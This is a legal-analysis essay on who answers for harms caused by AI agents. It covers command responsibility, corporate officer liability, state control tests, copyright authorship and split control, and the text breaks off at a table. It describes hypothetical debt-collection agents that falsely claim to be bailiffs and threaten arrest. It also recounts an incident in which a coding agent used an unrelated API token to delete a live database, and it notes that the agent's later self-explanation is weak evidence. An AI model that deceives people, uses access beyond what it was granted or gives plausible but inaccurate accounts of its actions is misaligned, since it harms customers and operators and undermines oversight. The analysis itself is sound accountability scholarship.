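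The appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure, and that trial judges must identify what the commander should have done in the actual circumstances. They added, in a passage that *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018) reprints, that a court cannot fault a commander's measures "merely because of shortfalls in their execution". They also thought the trial judges had underestimated the difficulties of "a remote commander sending troops to a foreign country". A contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* objects that the majority's standard is quite low for a rule containing the words "all" and "necessary".

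### Forty agents and one engineer

Command responsibility punishes an omission, so a prosecutor does not need to prove that anyone ordered the harm. The doctrine therefore seems well suited to people who supervise AI agents. Suppose Ines, an engineer at an energy company, supervises 40 AI agents that text customers about unpaid bills. She has told them to collect as much overdue money as they can. On Monday, one agent tells a customer that it is a court bailiff and will have him arrested unless he pays that day. The customer pays and then complains. Ines reads the complaint, sees that the bill is paid and closes the case. On Thursday, several other agents send the same threat to 200 customers.

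A human debt collector who did this would probably be guilty of fraud. Fraud is not an international crime, so command responsibility would not apply to Ines even if she supervised people. Her case still shows, by analogy, how each element would work.

Ines probably has effective control, because she can pause any agent and install a filter that blocks messages mentioning arrest. The agents send thousands of messages an hour, so she could not have caught Monday's threat in time, but she then had three days to prevent Thursday's. In some ways she has more control than a general. Yamashita's lawyers said troops had disobeyed his order to withdraw from Manila, whereas Ines's filter would apply to all 40 agents within seconds, without officers to pass it on. A written instruction would be less reliable, as the PocketOS incident showed.

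Ines also had a warning, because she read the complaint. One soldier's crime is often weak evidence about what the others will do, but if all 40 agents run on the same model with the same instructions, Monday's threat is much stronger evidence about the other 39. A court should therefore be quicker to find that Ines was on notice than if one of 40 human debt collectors had made the threat.

But suppose she never opened the complaint, because it was one of 900 alerts that day. A court applying the military standard might find she should have known about it. Under the civilian standard, which applies to an engineer, she would probably not be held responsible, because she did not consciously disregard a message she had not read. The civilian standard therefore rewards supervisors for not reading their alerts, unless they avoid them deliberately.

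According to the Case Matrix Network, the judges who tried the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić defined necessary measures as those appropriate for fulfilling the superior's duty, and reasonable measures as those within the superior's material powers. The filter was both necessary and reasonable. Ines might also have done enough by passing the complaint to the company's lawyers. In *Hadžihasanović*, the appeals judges accepted a report to a local prosecutor, together with disciplinary sanctions, although a military prosecutor would probably have been more suitable. If Ines had installed a sensible filter that missed some of the threats, *Bemba* suggests that those misses alone would not make her guilty. But she did nothing, so she satisfies all three elements.

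### A subordinate that cannot commit a crime

She would still not be guilty, because none of her subordinates committed a crime. Fraud requires dishonesty, and the law does not recognise an AI agent as having a mind. Article 28 has the same limitation, since it refers to crimes "committed by forces" under the commander's control, and a weapon or a program is not a member of any forces.

Some scholars would treat the harmful result as if it were the subordinate's crime. This resembles the suggestion that courts should ask whether a human employee who did what the agent did would have been negligent. This approach works less well for grave crimes, because they usually depend on what the perpetrator intended or knew. A soldier who shells a school commits a war crime if he knew it was full of children, but he may have made a tragic mistake if he reasonably thought it was a barracks. When an autonomous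 weapon destroys the school, asking what a human would have been guilty of doesn't settle what the court should assume that human knew.

A more orthodox approach is to look for a guilty human below the commander. If an officer launches a weapon intending it to hit a school, the officer has committed a crime, and the officer's commander can be responsible for failing to prevent or punish it. This applies the doctrine as written, but it works only when someone in the chain is already guilty, and then there is no accountability gap to close.

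The ability to punish can be enough to give a superior effective control. The Case Matrix Network quotes appeals judges who said that the ability to prevent a crime is "not necessarily a prerequisite" for such control. This matters when a superior learns of a crime only afterwards. Commanders also rely on punishment to deter further crimes, and in *Hadžihasanović* the judges noted that soldiers are likely to see a failure to punish as acceptance, if not encouragement.

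Nobody can punish an AI agent in a way that would deter it. The nearest substitute is to correct it by restricting its tools, changing its instructions or reporting the fault to its developer. A legislature could require this. Ines's silence after Monday did not make the other agents more likely to issue threats, but an uncorrected threat could still make similar ones more likely if the developer trains later versions on tasks that ended in payment.

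Speed and opacity can also remove effective control. If an agent completes a harmful act in seconds, or its interaction log is too long for anyone to follow, a supervisor with a stop button can still do little to prevent harm. How well people oversee such systems is an empirical question, but because the doctrine depends on actual power, a supervisor becomes harder to convict as the agent becomes faster and harder to understand.

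### The dispute over autonomous weapons

Philosophers and lawyers have debated these problems mainly in relation to weapons. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow considered blaming the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and rejected all three. As a weapon becomes more autonomous, the officer's orders determine less of what it attacks, and blaming the officer becomes less fair. Sparrow did not think punishing a machine made sense. Because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for deaths, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

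Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that a robot could not commit a crime for which its commander would be responsible, because it lacks the mental element a crime requires. Even if it could, they argued, the commander would often have no reason to expect the act and no means of stopping it in time, and could not punish the robot afterwards. They also thought civil claims would rarely succeed, partly because the law protects militaries and their suppliers from many lawsuits. They called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

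The law professor Peter Margulies replied that commanders can keep enough control with enough effort. In *Making Autonomous Weapons Accountable*, he proposes a standard of "dynamic diligence". Commanders would have to reassess the weapon's performance frequently, limit such things as where and how long it operates, and have an interface that lets people understand and override it. A commander who neglected these duties could be responsible for the resulting harm. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, makes a related proposal that commanders record limits on a system in advance, when they have time to deliberate.

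These proposals address speed better than the missing crime. A commander who sets careful limits at noon can control a strike at midnight, just as Ines could have controlled Thursday's messages by acting on Monday. But a careless commander still has no guilty subordinate, so legislators or judges would have to extend the doctrine. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, likewise argue that the current theory of command responsibility "will need to shift".

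In *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), James Kraska argues that there is no gap because commanders are directly accountable for the weapons they choose to use, including AI weapons. This is convincing as a principle of military discipline. A navy can dismiss a captain who was asleep when the ship ran aground, without proving intent. A criminal court needs more, as the example of the general and the school showed. However, Sparrow's argument is open to the same objection as Matthias's, because the officer still decides whether to launch the weapon.

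*Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) proposes the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control. This seems a better use of the doctrine. As a design standard, it would apply whether or not software can commit a crime, and it would require an identifiable person who could stop the system, would learn if it misbehaved, and had some way to respond.

### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments have not settled the matter either. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. An expert group has been drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons under a 2023 mandate. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported using its text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 29 October, 163 states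 voted in a UN General Assembly committee to move to negotiations. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will then decide whether it should be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful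 human control.

Even a binding treaty might not define when a commander is guilty. The convention's members agreed in non-binding principles in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to machines and that autonomous weapons should operate within a responsible chain of human command. The principles do not make it an offence to break that chain.

### Responsible corporate officers

The American responsible corporate officer doctrine avoids the problem of the missing crime. Managers can be guilty of a company's offence even if they did not take part in it or know about it. Joseph Dotterweich managed a Buffalo company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were mislabelled or below standard. In *United States v Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four. The food and drug statute did not require awareness of wrongdoing,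 and the majority thought it better to place the risk on people who could at least inform themselves than on a helpless public.

*United States v Park* (1975) concerned rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. After inspectors first found them, John Park, the company's president, left the problem to subordinates he trusted, and when the inspectors returned they found rodents again. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and he had not done so. His fines totalled $250. The court allowed a defence for officers who were "powerless" to prevent the violation.

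Prosecutors did not have to show that any of Park's employees was guilty of an offence. The offence was keeping food in unclean conditions, regardless of who had let the rodents in. AI agents could easily cause violations of this kind. If a legislature made it an offence for a company to threaten debtors with arrest, regardless of intent, then after Thursday a court applying *Park* could convict the director in charge of debt collection, even if the director had never heard of Monday's complaint. Ines could be guilty too if she had enough authority.

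The doctrine closes the gap only where the legislature has created an offence without a mental element. Courts have applied it mainly to laws on food, drugs and other public dangers, and it would not help with fraud or computer intrusion as now defined. It can also misplace blame, because a director with thousands of employees may have had no real chance of noticing a problem. That risk was easier to accept when the penalty was $250, but in *United States v DeCoster* (2016) an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg producers whose company had caused a salmonella outbreak, although they had not admitted to knowing that the eggs were contaminated.

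### When a state answers for a militia

International law also uses control to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group that it supports. This responsibility creates obligations for the state, such as paying reparations, rather than criminal liability for individuals. In *Nicaragua v United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and armed. The court held that the United States would be responsible for the contras' violations only if it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. The court found that it did not, and held it responsible only for its own conduct, which included laying mines in Nicaraguan harbours.

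"Effective control" has different meanings in command responsibility and state responsibility. A commander has effective control if they are able to prevent or punish crimes. Under *Nicaragua*, a state must have directed the particular operation, so a state that could stop a militia, for example by cutting off its money, may still not be responsible for what the militia does.

In the *Tadić* appeal (1999), the Yugoslavia tribunal thought this too strict for organised armed groups. It held that "overall control" is enough, which means that the state equips or finances the group and helps to plan its military activities in general. The state need not have given instructions for any particular crime. For individuals and unorganised groups, the tribunal still required specific instructions or later public approval. In a 2007 case about the genocide at Srebrenica, the International Court of Justice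 rejected the overall control test for state responsibility. It found that Serbia was not responsible for the genocide itself but had broken its separate duty to try to prevent it.

The two tests lead to opposite results when instructions are loose. Telling agents to collect overdue money is general direction, so by analogy with *Nicaragua*, Ines's company would not be responsible for the threats. By analogy with *Tadić*, it would be, because it equips the agents, pays for them and organises their work. *Tadić* is the better model for a company with many agents, since the company benefits from their coordinated work without having to direct each step. It is less helpful for Heyneman, who sent out a single agent.

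Both tests concern groups of people who make their own decisions. If a state's intelligence service used AI agents to attack a foreign network, lawyers would probably treat the agents as equipment and the attack as the state's own act.

### Escaping by giving up control

If responsibility depends on control, people can reduce their responsibility by giving up control. A company could remove the stop button for its agents, let them run too fast for anyone to follow, and then argue that nobody could have prevented the harm.

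Enver Hadžihasanović's case shows this weakness. He commanded a corps of the Bosnian army that fought alongside the El Mujahedin detachment. The trial judges observed that nothing had forced the corps to use the detachment, and that by using it, its commanders "accepted all the consequences of their decisions". The appeals judges disagreed that this made Hadžihasanović responsible as a superior. Neither benefiting from a unit nor the absence of anyone else in control proves effective control over it. By this reasoning, a company that profits from AI agents it cannot stop is not their superior, even if no one else is.

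*Bemba* may have a similar effect. The majority treated Bemba's distance from his troops as a limit on what he could do, although he had sent them abroad himself. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* argues that the judgment does not adequately address the issues raised by its reasoning about a remote commander.

Giving up control can itself be the fault, as it is for a drunk driver. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) opens by quoting Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the US Navy's nuclear programme, on responsibility: "You may delegate it". His point was that responsibility stays with the person who delegates it. A court could therefore ask what control a company had when it deployed its agents, and why it didn't keep more.

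The appeals judges in *Hadžihasanović* said that benefiting from the detachment might entail "some form of responsibility" if prosecutors charged it properly, but not command responsibility. *Park* goes further by requiring managers to look for problems and set up ways to prevent them. In *United States v Y. Hata & Co.* (1976), a company in Hawaii had birds in its food warehouse and was waiting for materials to build a cage around the food. An appeals court rejected its defence that it had been powerless, because the company could have built the cage earlier.

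However, giving up control is often sensible. A patient with an automatic insulin pump gives up control of each dose because the pump is usually better at it, and a rule that punished this would make people less safe. Giving up control should count against someone only if they do it without a good reason or an adequate substitute, such as limits on what the agent can do. Ines's company had good reason not to read every message, but no good reason to leave out a filter after Monday.

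The punishment should also match the fault. Convicting a careless supervisor of 200 frauds would be excessive, and a separate offence of failing to supervise is simpler. Germany has one in its code of international crimes. Commanders who knowingly let subordinates commit a crime face the same punishment as the perpetrators, while those who negligently fail to supervise them face at most three years in prison. The German offence still requires a crime by a subordinate, so a legislature adapting it for AI agents would have to specify the harm that the supervisor should have prevented.

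## Creative control: why the test for credit is a poor test for blame

The tests described so far are used to decide who answers for a wrong. Copyright law also has a test of control, but courts use it to decide who gets the credit for a work and can own it. The author is the person who determined the work's expression, meaning the particular words, shapes or sounds rather than the general idea. Someone who gives an AI agent a loose instruction may determine very little of the expression but can still be responsible for what the agent produces, as copyright law itself shows.

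### Photographs, statues and maps

Napoleon Sarony photographed Oscar Wilde in 1882, and a lithographic company sold copies of the portrait without permission. The company argued that a camera only records what is in front of it, so a photograph has no author. In *Burrow-Giles v Sarony* (1884), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because Sarony had posed Wilde, arranged the costume and draperies, and planned the light and shade, all of which showed in the photograph.

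In *CCNV v Reid* (1989), a charity for homeless people had hired the sculptor James Earl Reid to make a modern Nativity scene showing a homeless family. The charity's members came up with the idea, visited his studio and made suggestions. The Supreme Court said that the author is generally the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". An employer counts as the author of its employees' work, but the court applied the employment test from agency law and found that Reid was an independent contractor. Commissioning the statue therefore did not in itself make the charity its owner.

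Lower courts have decided other cases that fall between these two. In one, a man assembled a set of maps and told a printer in detail how to combine them. An appeals court held that he could be the author because the printer had only followed his directions. In another, a woman explained to programmers what her company's software should do, and the court held that she was not an author because she had only described what she wanted. An instruction to an AI agent is usually much more like hers than the map-maker's.

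### 624 prompts

In 2022 Jason Allen won first prize at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he had made mostly with the AI generator Midjourney. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register it, and Allen sued. The Office's brief, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes how he worked. Allen entered text prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four images each time. He picked one, asked for variations on it, chose the version he liked best, and then retouched and enlarged it with other software.

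The office compared the prompts to a collector's instructions to a commissioned artist. Its evidence included twelve images that Midjourney had made from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". All showed a green owl-shaped jug, but the shapes, shades and eyes differed widely. According to Midjourney's documentation, asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The office also saw no sign that Allen's first 623 prompts had affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. It took the large number of attempts as evidence of how little control he had. His effort did not count in his favour either, because the Supreme Court held in 1991 that hard work alone does not earn copyright.

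Allen replied that photographers also rely on luck and still own their pictures. The office answered that it did not object to randomness itself, but that if one prompt can produce a dozen quite different pictures, its author did not decide what any of them would look like. This seems right for the version of Midjourney that Allen used. It is less convincing for newer tools that let a user move one lamp in a picture without changing the rest, which is closer to what Sarony did in his studio. The office noted in a footnote to its brief that the case does not concern such tools.

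The office also says Allen could probably have registered his own retouching if he had disclaimed the part that Midjourney generated, but he declined. Both sides have asked the judge to rule without a trial, and the case was still pending in early 2026.

The U.S. Copyright Office had set out its general position a year earlier, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. Its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control, given how generally available systems work. People keep the copyright in their own work if it is still perceptible in the output. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, one of the office's examples was an AI-generated picture of a cat in a robe. The prompt had not specified the cat's breed, size or pose, or mentioned the human hand that appeared in the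 picture.

A user who gives an agent a loose instruction has even less creative control than Allen had. If Allen had told an agent to "make something that could win at the state fair" and done nothing more, the agent would also have written the prompts and chosen the final image.

### Works without an author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler went further than Allen and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author of a picture. In *Thaler v Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register the picture. The court relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, under which copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and some rights pass to a widow or widower. These provisions don't fit a machine, which has no lifespan or spouse. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme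 Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The appeals court did not say how much a human must contribute, because Thaler had claimed that the machine worked alone.

An employer cannot solve this problem by claiming the work as its own. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that the employer's rights depend on the work having a human author. Similarly, vicarious liability does not apply when nobody has committed a wrong.

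Courts in other countries have been more willing to grant copyright. In *Li v Liu* (2023), Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman, which Liu then used online without permission. The Beijing Internet Court gave Li copyright because Li had made an "intellectual investment" by choosing the prompts and settings and adjusting them after seeing the results. It awarded Li 500 yuan (about $70). Allen would probably have had a strong claim under this reasoning. Chinese courts do not protect every such image, though. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs, partly because the designer could not produce records of how they had been made.

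Since 1988, when a computer generates a work that has no human author, UK law has treated whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for creating it as the author. This rule comes closer than the American test to the questions that matter for blame, since it depends on who set the process going. However, both the user and the developer make arrangements. In *Nova v Mazooma* (2006), the High Court decided that the author of the images shown on screen during a video game was the programmer, not the player. The government began consulting in December 2024 on whether to abolish the rule.

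### Mara's poster

Suppose Mara is opening a café in Chicago and wants a poster. She enters 400 prompts into an image generator, chooses a picture of a fox pouring coffee in a crowded street, and has it printed. Three people then contact her lawyer.

A rival café has copied the picture. Mara can do very little about it, because in the Copyright Office's view she is not the picture's author.

If a publisher complains that the fox is almost identical to one in its picture books, Mara cannot defend herself by saying that the fox isn't hers. In the United States, a person can infringe copyright by making or distributing copies without meaning to or even knowing about the original. In 1976 a court held that George Harrison had infringed an earlier song in "My Sweet Lord", although it accepted that he had copied it subconsciously. Innocence mainly affects how much the infringer owes. A court can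 reduce statutory damages to $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect infringement.

Finally, a local councillor recognises his face on a man in the background who is pocketing an envelope of cash. Mara may be liable for that too, because defamation law applies to people who publish a falsehood as well as those who create it.

One difficulty with the publisher's claim is that an artist who draws a similar fox by coincidence has copied nothing and so does not infringe. Mara had never heard of the picture books, but the model's developer may have trained it on them. To hold her liable, a court would have to treat the model's exposure to the books as enough to make her poster a copy. That is probably the right result, since otherwise anyone could avoid liability for copying a protected character by using a model they knew nothing about.

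Two American lawsuits suggest that courts will treat users of AI images much like users of any other images. A freelance artist accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to base book covers on his work. The judge dismissed the claims, at least for now, because the artist had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. In the other case, a film company alleged that Tesla had used AI to imitate a scene from *Blade Runner 2049* after failing to get permission. The judge left Tesla's fair use defence for a later stage, according to Mondaq's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v Tesla Inc*. Neither outcome depended on whether the defendant was the author of the AI's picture.

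### Who made the copy?

American courts require some control before they hold a person directly liable for copyright infringement. They call this requirement volitional conduct, which roughly means that the defendant did something to cause the copy at issue to exist, rather than just running a system that others used.

The idea comes from *Religious Technology Center v Netcom* (1995). A critic of Scientology posted some of its texts to an online discussion group, and Netcom's computers automatically stored and passed on copies. The court held that Netcom had not directly infringed, because liability required "some element of volition or causation". In the *Cablevision* case (2008), a television company let customers record programmes on its servers. An appeals court held that the customer made each copy by pressing the record button. The court distinguished between asking a human employee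 to copy something and giving a command to a system that "automatically obeys".

An AI agent fits neither half of this distinction well, because it is not an employee but does not simply obey either. Cablevision's customers chose the programme they wanted to record, while Mara asked for a fox and did not choose the particular one she got. In a 2014 case about another television service, Justice Scalia, dissenting, suggested asking who selects the content. A copy shop's customers select what they copy, so they are responsible for it, but a video-on-demand service selects its own content. If a model produces a protected character from an innocent prompt, that reasoning suggests that the developer is responsible. But the developer did not choose that character for Mara either, at least not in the way that a video service chooses its films.

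The difficulty disappears for Mara once she sends the poster to the printer, because she has then chosen that image and ordered copies of it. It returns if she tells an agent to "design a new poster every day and post it online", because she has done nothing directed at the fox picture on the day it appears. A court could follow the instrument rule and treat starting the agent as her volitional act, which seems reasonable because she wanted it to publish pictures. If the court instead required her to have chosen the particular picture, and applied the same standard to the developer, nobody would be directly liable. That would be an accountability gap, because a human designer who had copied the fox would be directly liable.

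### Supervision and profit

A person who did not make the copy can still be liable for vicarious infringement. The claimant must show that the defendant had the right and ability to supervise the infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringement, but need not show that the defendant knew about it. In *Shapiro, Bernstein v H.L. Green* (1963), a chain of department stores was liable for bootleg records sold by a business that rented space in its shops. The chain could tell the business how to behave and took a percentage of its sales.

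This rule covers more relationships than an employer's vicarious liability, since the infringer does not have to be an employee. It could apply to AI developers, because they can often filter prompts and suspend accounts. Financial interest is harder to prove than control. Record companies sued Cox, an American internet provider, because its subscribers were pirating music. In 2024 an appeals court held that Cox was not vicariously liable, because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed. An AI company with a flat subscription fee could make the same argument. Its opponents would reply that people subscribe partly to make pictures of famous characters.

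Vicarious infringement also requires a direct infringer. If Mara infringed directly, the developer may also be liable. If she did not, because the agent acted unprompted, the claim against the developer fails too, unless the developer itself infringed directly.

The more famous part of the Cox litigation concerned contributory infringement, which covers people who help others to infringe. In 2019 a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion after hearing that Cox kept many repeat infringers connected despite warnings. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a service provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended its service to be used to infringe, for instance by encouraging infringement or designing the service for it. Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) lists the decision among the year's most important in copyright. The ruling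 left the test for vicarious infringement unchanged.

Cox knew what its customers were doing and could have disconnected them. Under command responsibility, a military superior with that much knowledge and power would be guilty for doing nothing, but under the new rule a service provider is not even liable for damages as a contributor. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that Midjourney is using the ruling to try to narrow a lawsuit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal, and that the studios argue the ruling does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement.

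### "I'm not the author"

In copyright law, people can be responsible for an output they did not author. Someone who copies a work is not the author of what they copied, so if liability required authorship, every plagiarist would have a complete defence.

The argument also fails outside copyright. A newspaper can be liable for publishing a reader's letter. The Munich court held Google responsible for summaries that probably have no author under the Copyright Office's approach. If Heyneman had to pay only for terms he had determined himself, the organisers in Davos would have had no claim against anyone, because nobody determined the final price alone.

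People with little creative control often don't know what the output will contain, which matters for wrongs that require knowledge or intention. But what they know depends on what they saw, and Allen looked at hundreds of images before he chose one. The government said he "could only accept the entire image" or reject it and try again. Being able to reject a finished picture is weak evidence of authorship, since it contributes little to the picture's expression, but it is very good evidence of responsibility for publishing, because a person who looks at a picture and can reject it can prevent the harm.

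The difference between credit and blame is greater when an agent does the work. A user who reviews every output can veto it without being its author. A user who lets the agent publish overnight is not the author either and has no veto, so a court has to look at the earlier decision to give up the veto. Creative control does not help the court judge that decision, since the user would have had little of it in either case. If courts used creative control to assign blame, users could protect themselves by giving vaguer instructions.

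### The asymmetry between credit and blame

Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about morality in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*. They argue that people who use a language model to produce something good usually deserve less credit than if they had written it themselves, because it took less of their own skill and effort. But they can deserve full blame if the text is harmful, because carelessness takes no skill. Someone who publishes false medical advice without checking it is careless whether or not a model wrote it.

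This also happens without AI. A student who hands in a friend's essay earns no credit for its arguments but is fully to blame for the deception. AI makes such cases far more common, and it separates skill from output even when nobody is cheating. Allen's case also shows that moral credit differs from copyright. He may deserve some praise for his persistence, even if it cannot make him the legal author.

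*Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the public shares this view. In the study, 1,802 people in the United States, the UK, China and Singapore judged someone who had produced a beneficial or harmful text using no AI, a standard language model, or a model personalised on their own earlier writing. Participants generally gave more credit for a beneficial text produced with a personalised model than with a standard one. For harmful texts, the type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed writers more for using either kind of model than for using none.

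These results fit the theory fairly well. Credit seems to depend on how much of the output came from the person, while blame does not. But participants judged someone who had used a model to write a text, not someone who had left an agent to act alone overnight. People may be more forgiving when the user never saw the harmful step.

Public opinion may also be an unreliable guide here. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe (2003), a company chairman starts a programme purely for profit, knowing how it will affect the environment. When the side effect was harmful, 82% of participants said the chairman had caused it intentionally, compared with 23% when it was beneficial. People may therefore be quicker to blame than to praise even when the person's control and knowledge are the same. The better argument for the asymmetry is that credit and blame have different conditions, which a survey cannot establish.

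### Fluid agency

Some scholars think the problem is more fundamental, because often nobody can tell which contributions were human. Mukherjee and Chang introduced this argument in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) and developed it in their 2026 paper under the name "fluid agency". An agent's behaviour is *stochastic*, because chance affects each step and the differences accumulate. It is *dynamic*, because each response depends on the conversation so far. It is also *adaptive*, because the agent picks up its user's preferences without being told them.

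Mukherjee and Chang's main example is a research agent. If a legal scholar has often asked about comparative constitutional law, the agent may start adding foreign cases unprompted. The scholar reads them and asks new questions, which influence the agent in turn. A good idea about foreign law in the final report could then come from the agent's initiative or reflect the scholar's own interests. They call this "unmappability". They do not think an interaction log would solve it, since a log shows who typed what and when, but not where an idea came from.

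They conclude that rules that protect only the human parts of a work will fail when nobody can identify those parts. A separate rule for inseparable works would only move the dispute to whether a given work is separable. They therefore propose *functional equivalence*: if reasonable record-keeping does not reveal which parts came from a person or a machine, the law should treat human and machine contributions as equivalent and presume that the person who organised the process is the author. To benefit, that person would have to keep records such as prompts and edits, and certify that a human had reviewed and approved the final version. Others could rebut the presumption with clear evidence that the machine had worked alone.

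This proposal is sensible for copyright, though perhaps too generous, because someone who typed one sentence and approved the result might qualify if the records were ambiguous. The claim that contributions cannot be separated is also true only to a degree. Mukherjee and Chang themselves suggest that researchers could use large collections of logs to estimate how much of a work the human's prompts explain.

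They also argue that the same entanglement undermines liability for harm. In one of their examples, a company's hiring agent gradually develops discriminatory patterns that reflect neither company policy nor any employee's intention. The company profits from the agent but may escape responsibility, because nobody can trace the bias to training data, settings or later adaptation. They call this an "enterprise responsibility gap".

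The objection to this step is that courts rarely need to know where a harmful idea came from. Credit has to be divided, so it matters who contributed what, but several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, and a court can often make any one of them pay for all of it. In the hiring example, Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that American discrimination law already holds employers liable for biased tools, even if a vendor built them. A rejected applicant has to show the tool's effect but need not trace its bias to a source.

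Logs are more useful for liability than for authorship for the same reason. Heyneman's log could show the facts a court would want: what he had told the agent about money, when the agent accepted the price, and whether it had asked him first. It could not show, in any deep sense, who first had the idea of a sponsorship.

Courts could also seriously misplace blame if they applied functional equivalence literally to harm. In copyright, treating the machine's contribution as the human's gives that person a benefit they applied for, and the worst outcome is an undeserved copyright. But in a criminal trial, treating an agent's lie as if its user had told it would attribute dishonesty to someone who may have known nothing about the lie.

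Mukherjee and Chang do not propose this. For harm, they would put responsibility on those who could best manage the risk in advance, mainly through strict liability for developers and for organisations that deploy agents. This may well be a good policy, but it doesn't follow from equivalence between human and machine contributions. It depends on who made the design and deployment decisions, and they can usually be identified even when the agent's output cannot be separated from its user's ideas.

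Their proposal for copyright does suggest one legitimate link between credit and blame. If someone claims ownership of a work by certifying that they reviewed and approved it, they can hardly say later that they never looked at it. Claiming authorship can therefore be evidence of responsibility, although declining to claim it is not evidence of innocence.

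## When control is split among developer, deployer and user

Nadia, Rosa and Ines each put an agent to work, and the main question in each case was what that one person controlled. Most tests of control are designed for cases with one such person. The instrument rule depends on whose tool the program is, vicarious liability usually on a single employer's right to direct the work, and creative control on who determined the expression. Command responsibility is more flexible, because a captain and a general can both have effective control of the same soldier. But they belong to one chain of command, whereas the companies behind an AI agent usually don't take orders from each other.

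In agency law, a principal must be able, throughout the relationship, to assess the agent's performance, give it instructions and dismiss it, according to a Restatement comment quoted by Desai and Riedl. One person can do all three with a human assistant. Heyneman could instruct Tasklet and stop using it, but Shortwave and its model supplier were better placed to assess it and could change how it behaved.

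### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, a coding agent used by PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, deleted the company's database. The next day, its founder, Jer Crane, published a first-hand account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it found a login credential that did not match.

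The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for an API token, which works much like a password, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single command. The volume contained the live customer database. The backups seemed to have been deleted too, and the latest copy Crane could find was three months old.

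The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By Sunday, Railway had recovered the data. Its chief executive said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

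When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. What Crane calls a confession is good evidence that the rules existed, since anyone can check them, but weaker evidence of why the agent acted. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, cite research showing that a model's account of its reasoning can sound plausible but have little to do with how it reached its decision.

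Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's power could have been limited. Crane, who had created the token to manage the company's web domains, says that every Railway token had unlimited power and that nothing on the site warned him of this. Railway's engineer Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens were available, but concedes that the site did not make it obvious which one to pick. Both may be partly right, because most of the narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list limit where a token works, such as in one project, but not what it can do there. A token for the live site's domains might therefore still have been able to delete the live database.

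The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an AI agent access to the live system. Crane says that nobody made that decision, and that he left a token in a file without knowing what it could do and the agent found it.

### What each party could have prevented

Four parties had set some part of what the agent could do that afternoon.

| Party | What it set | What might have prevented the loss |
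|---|---|---|
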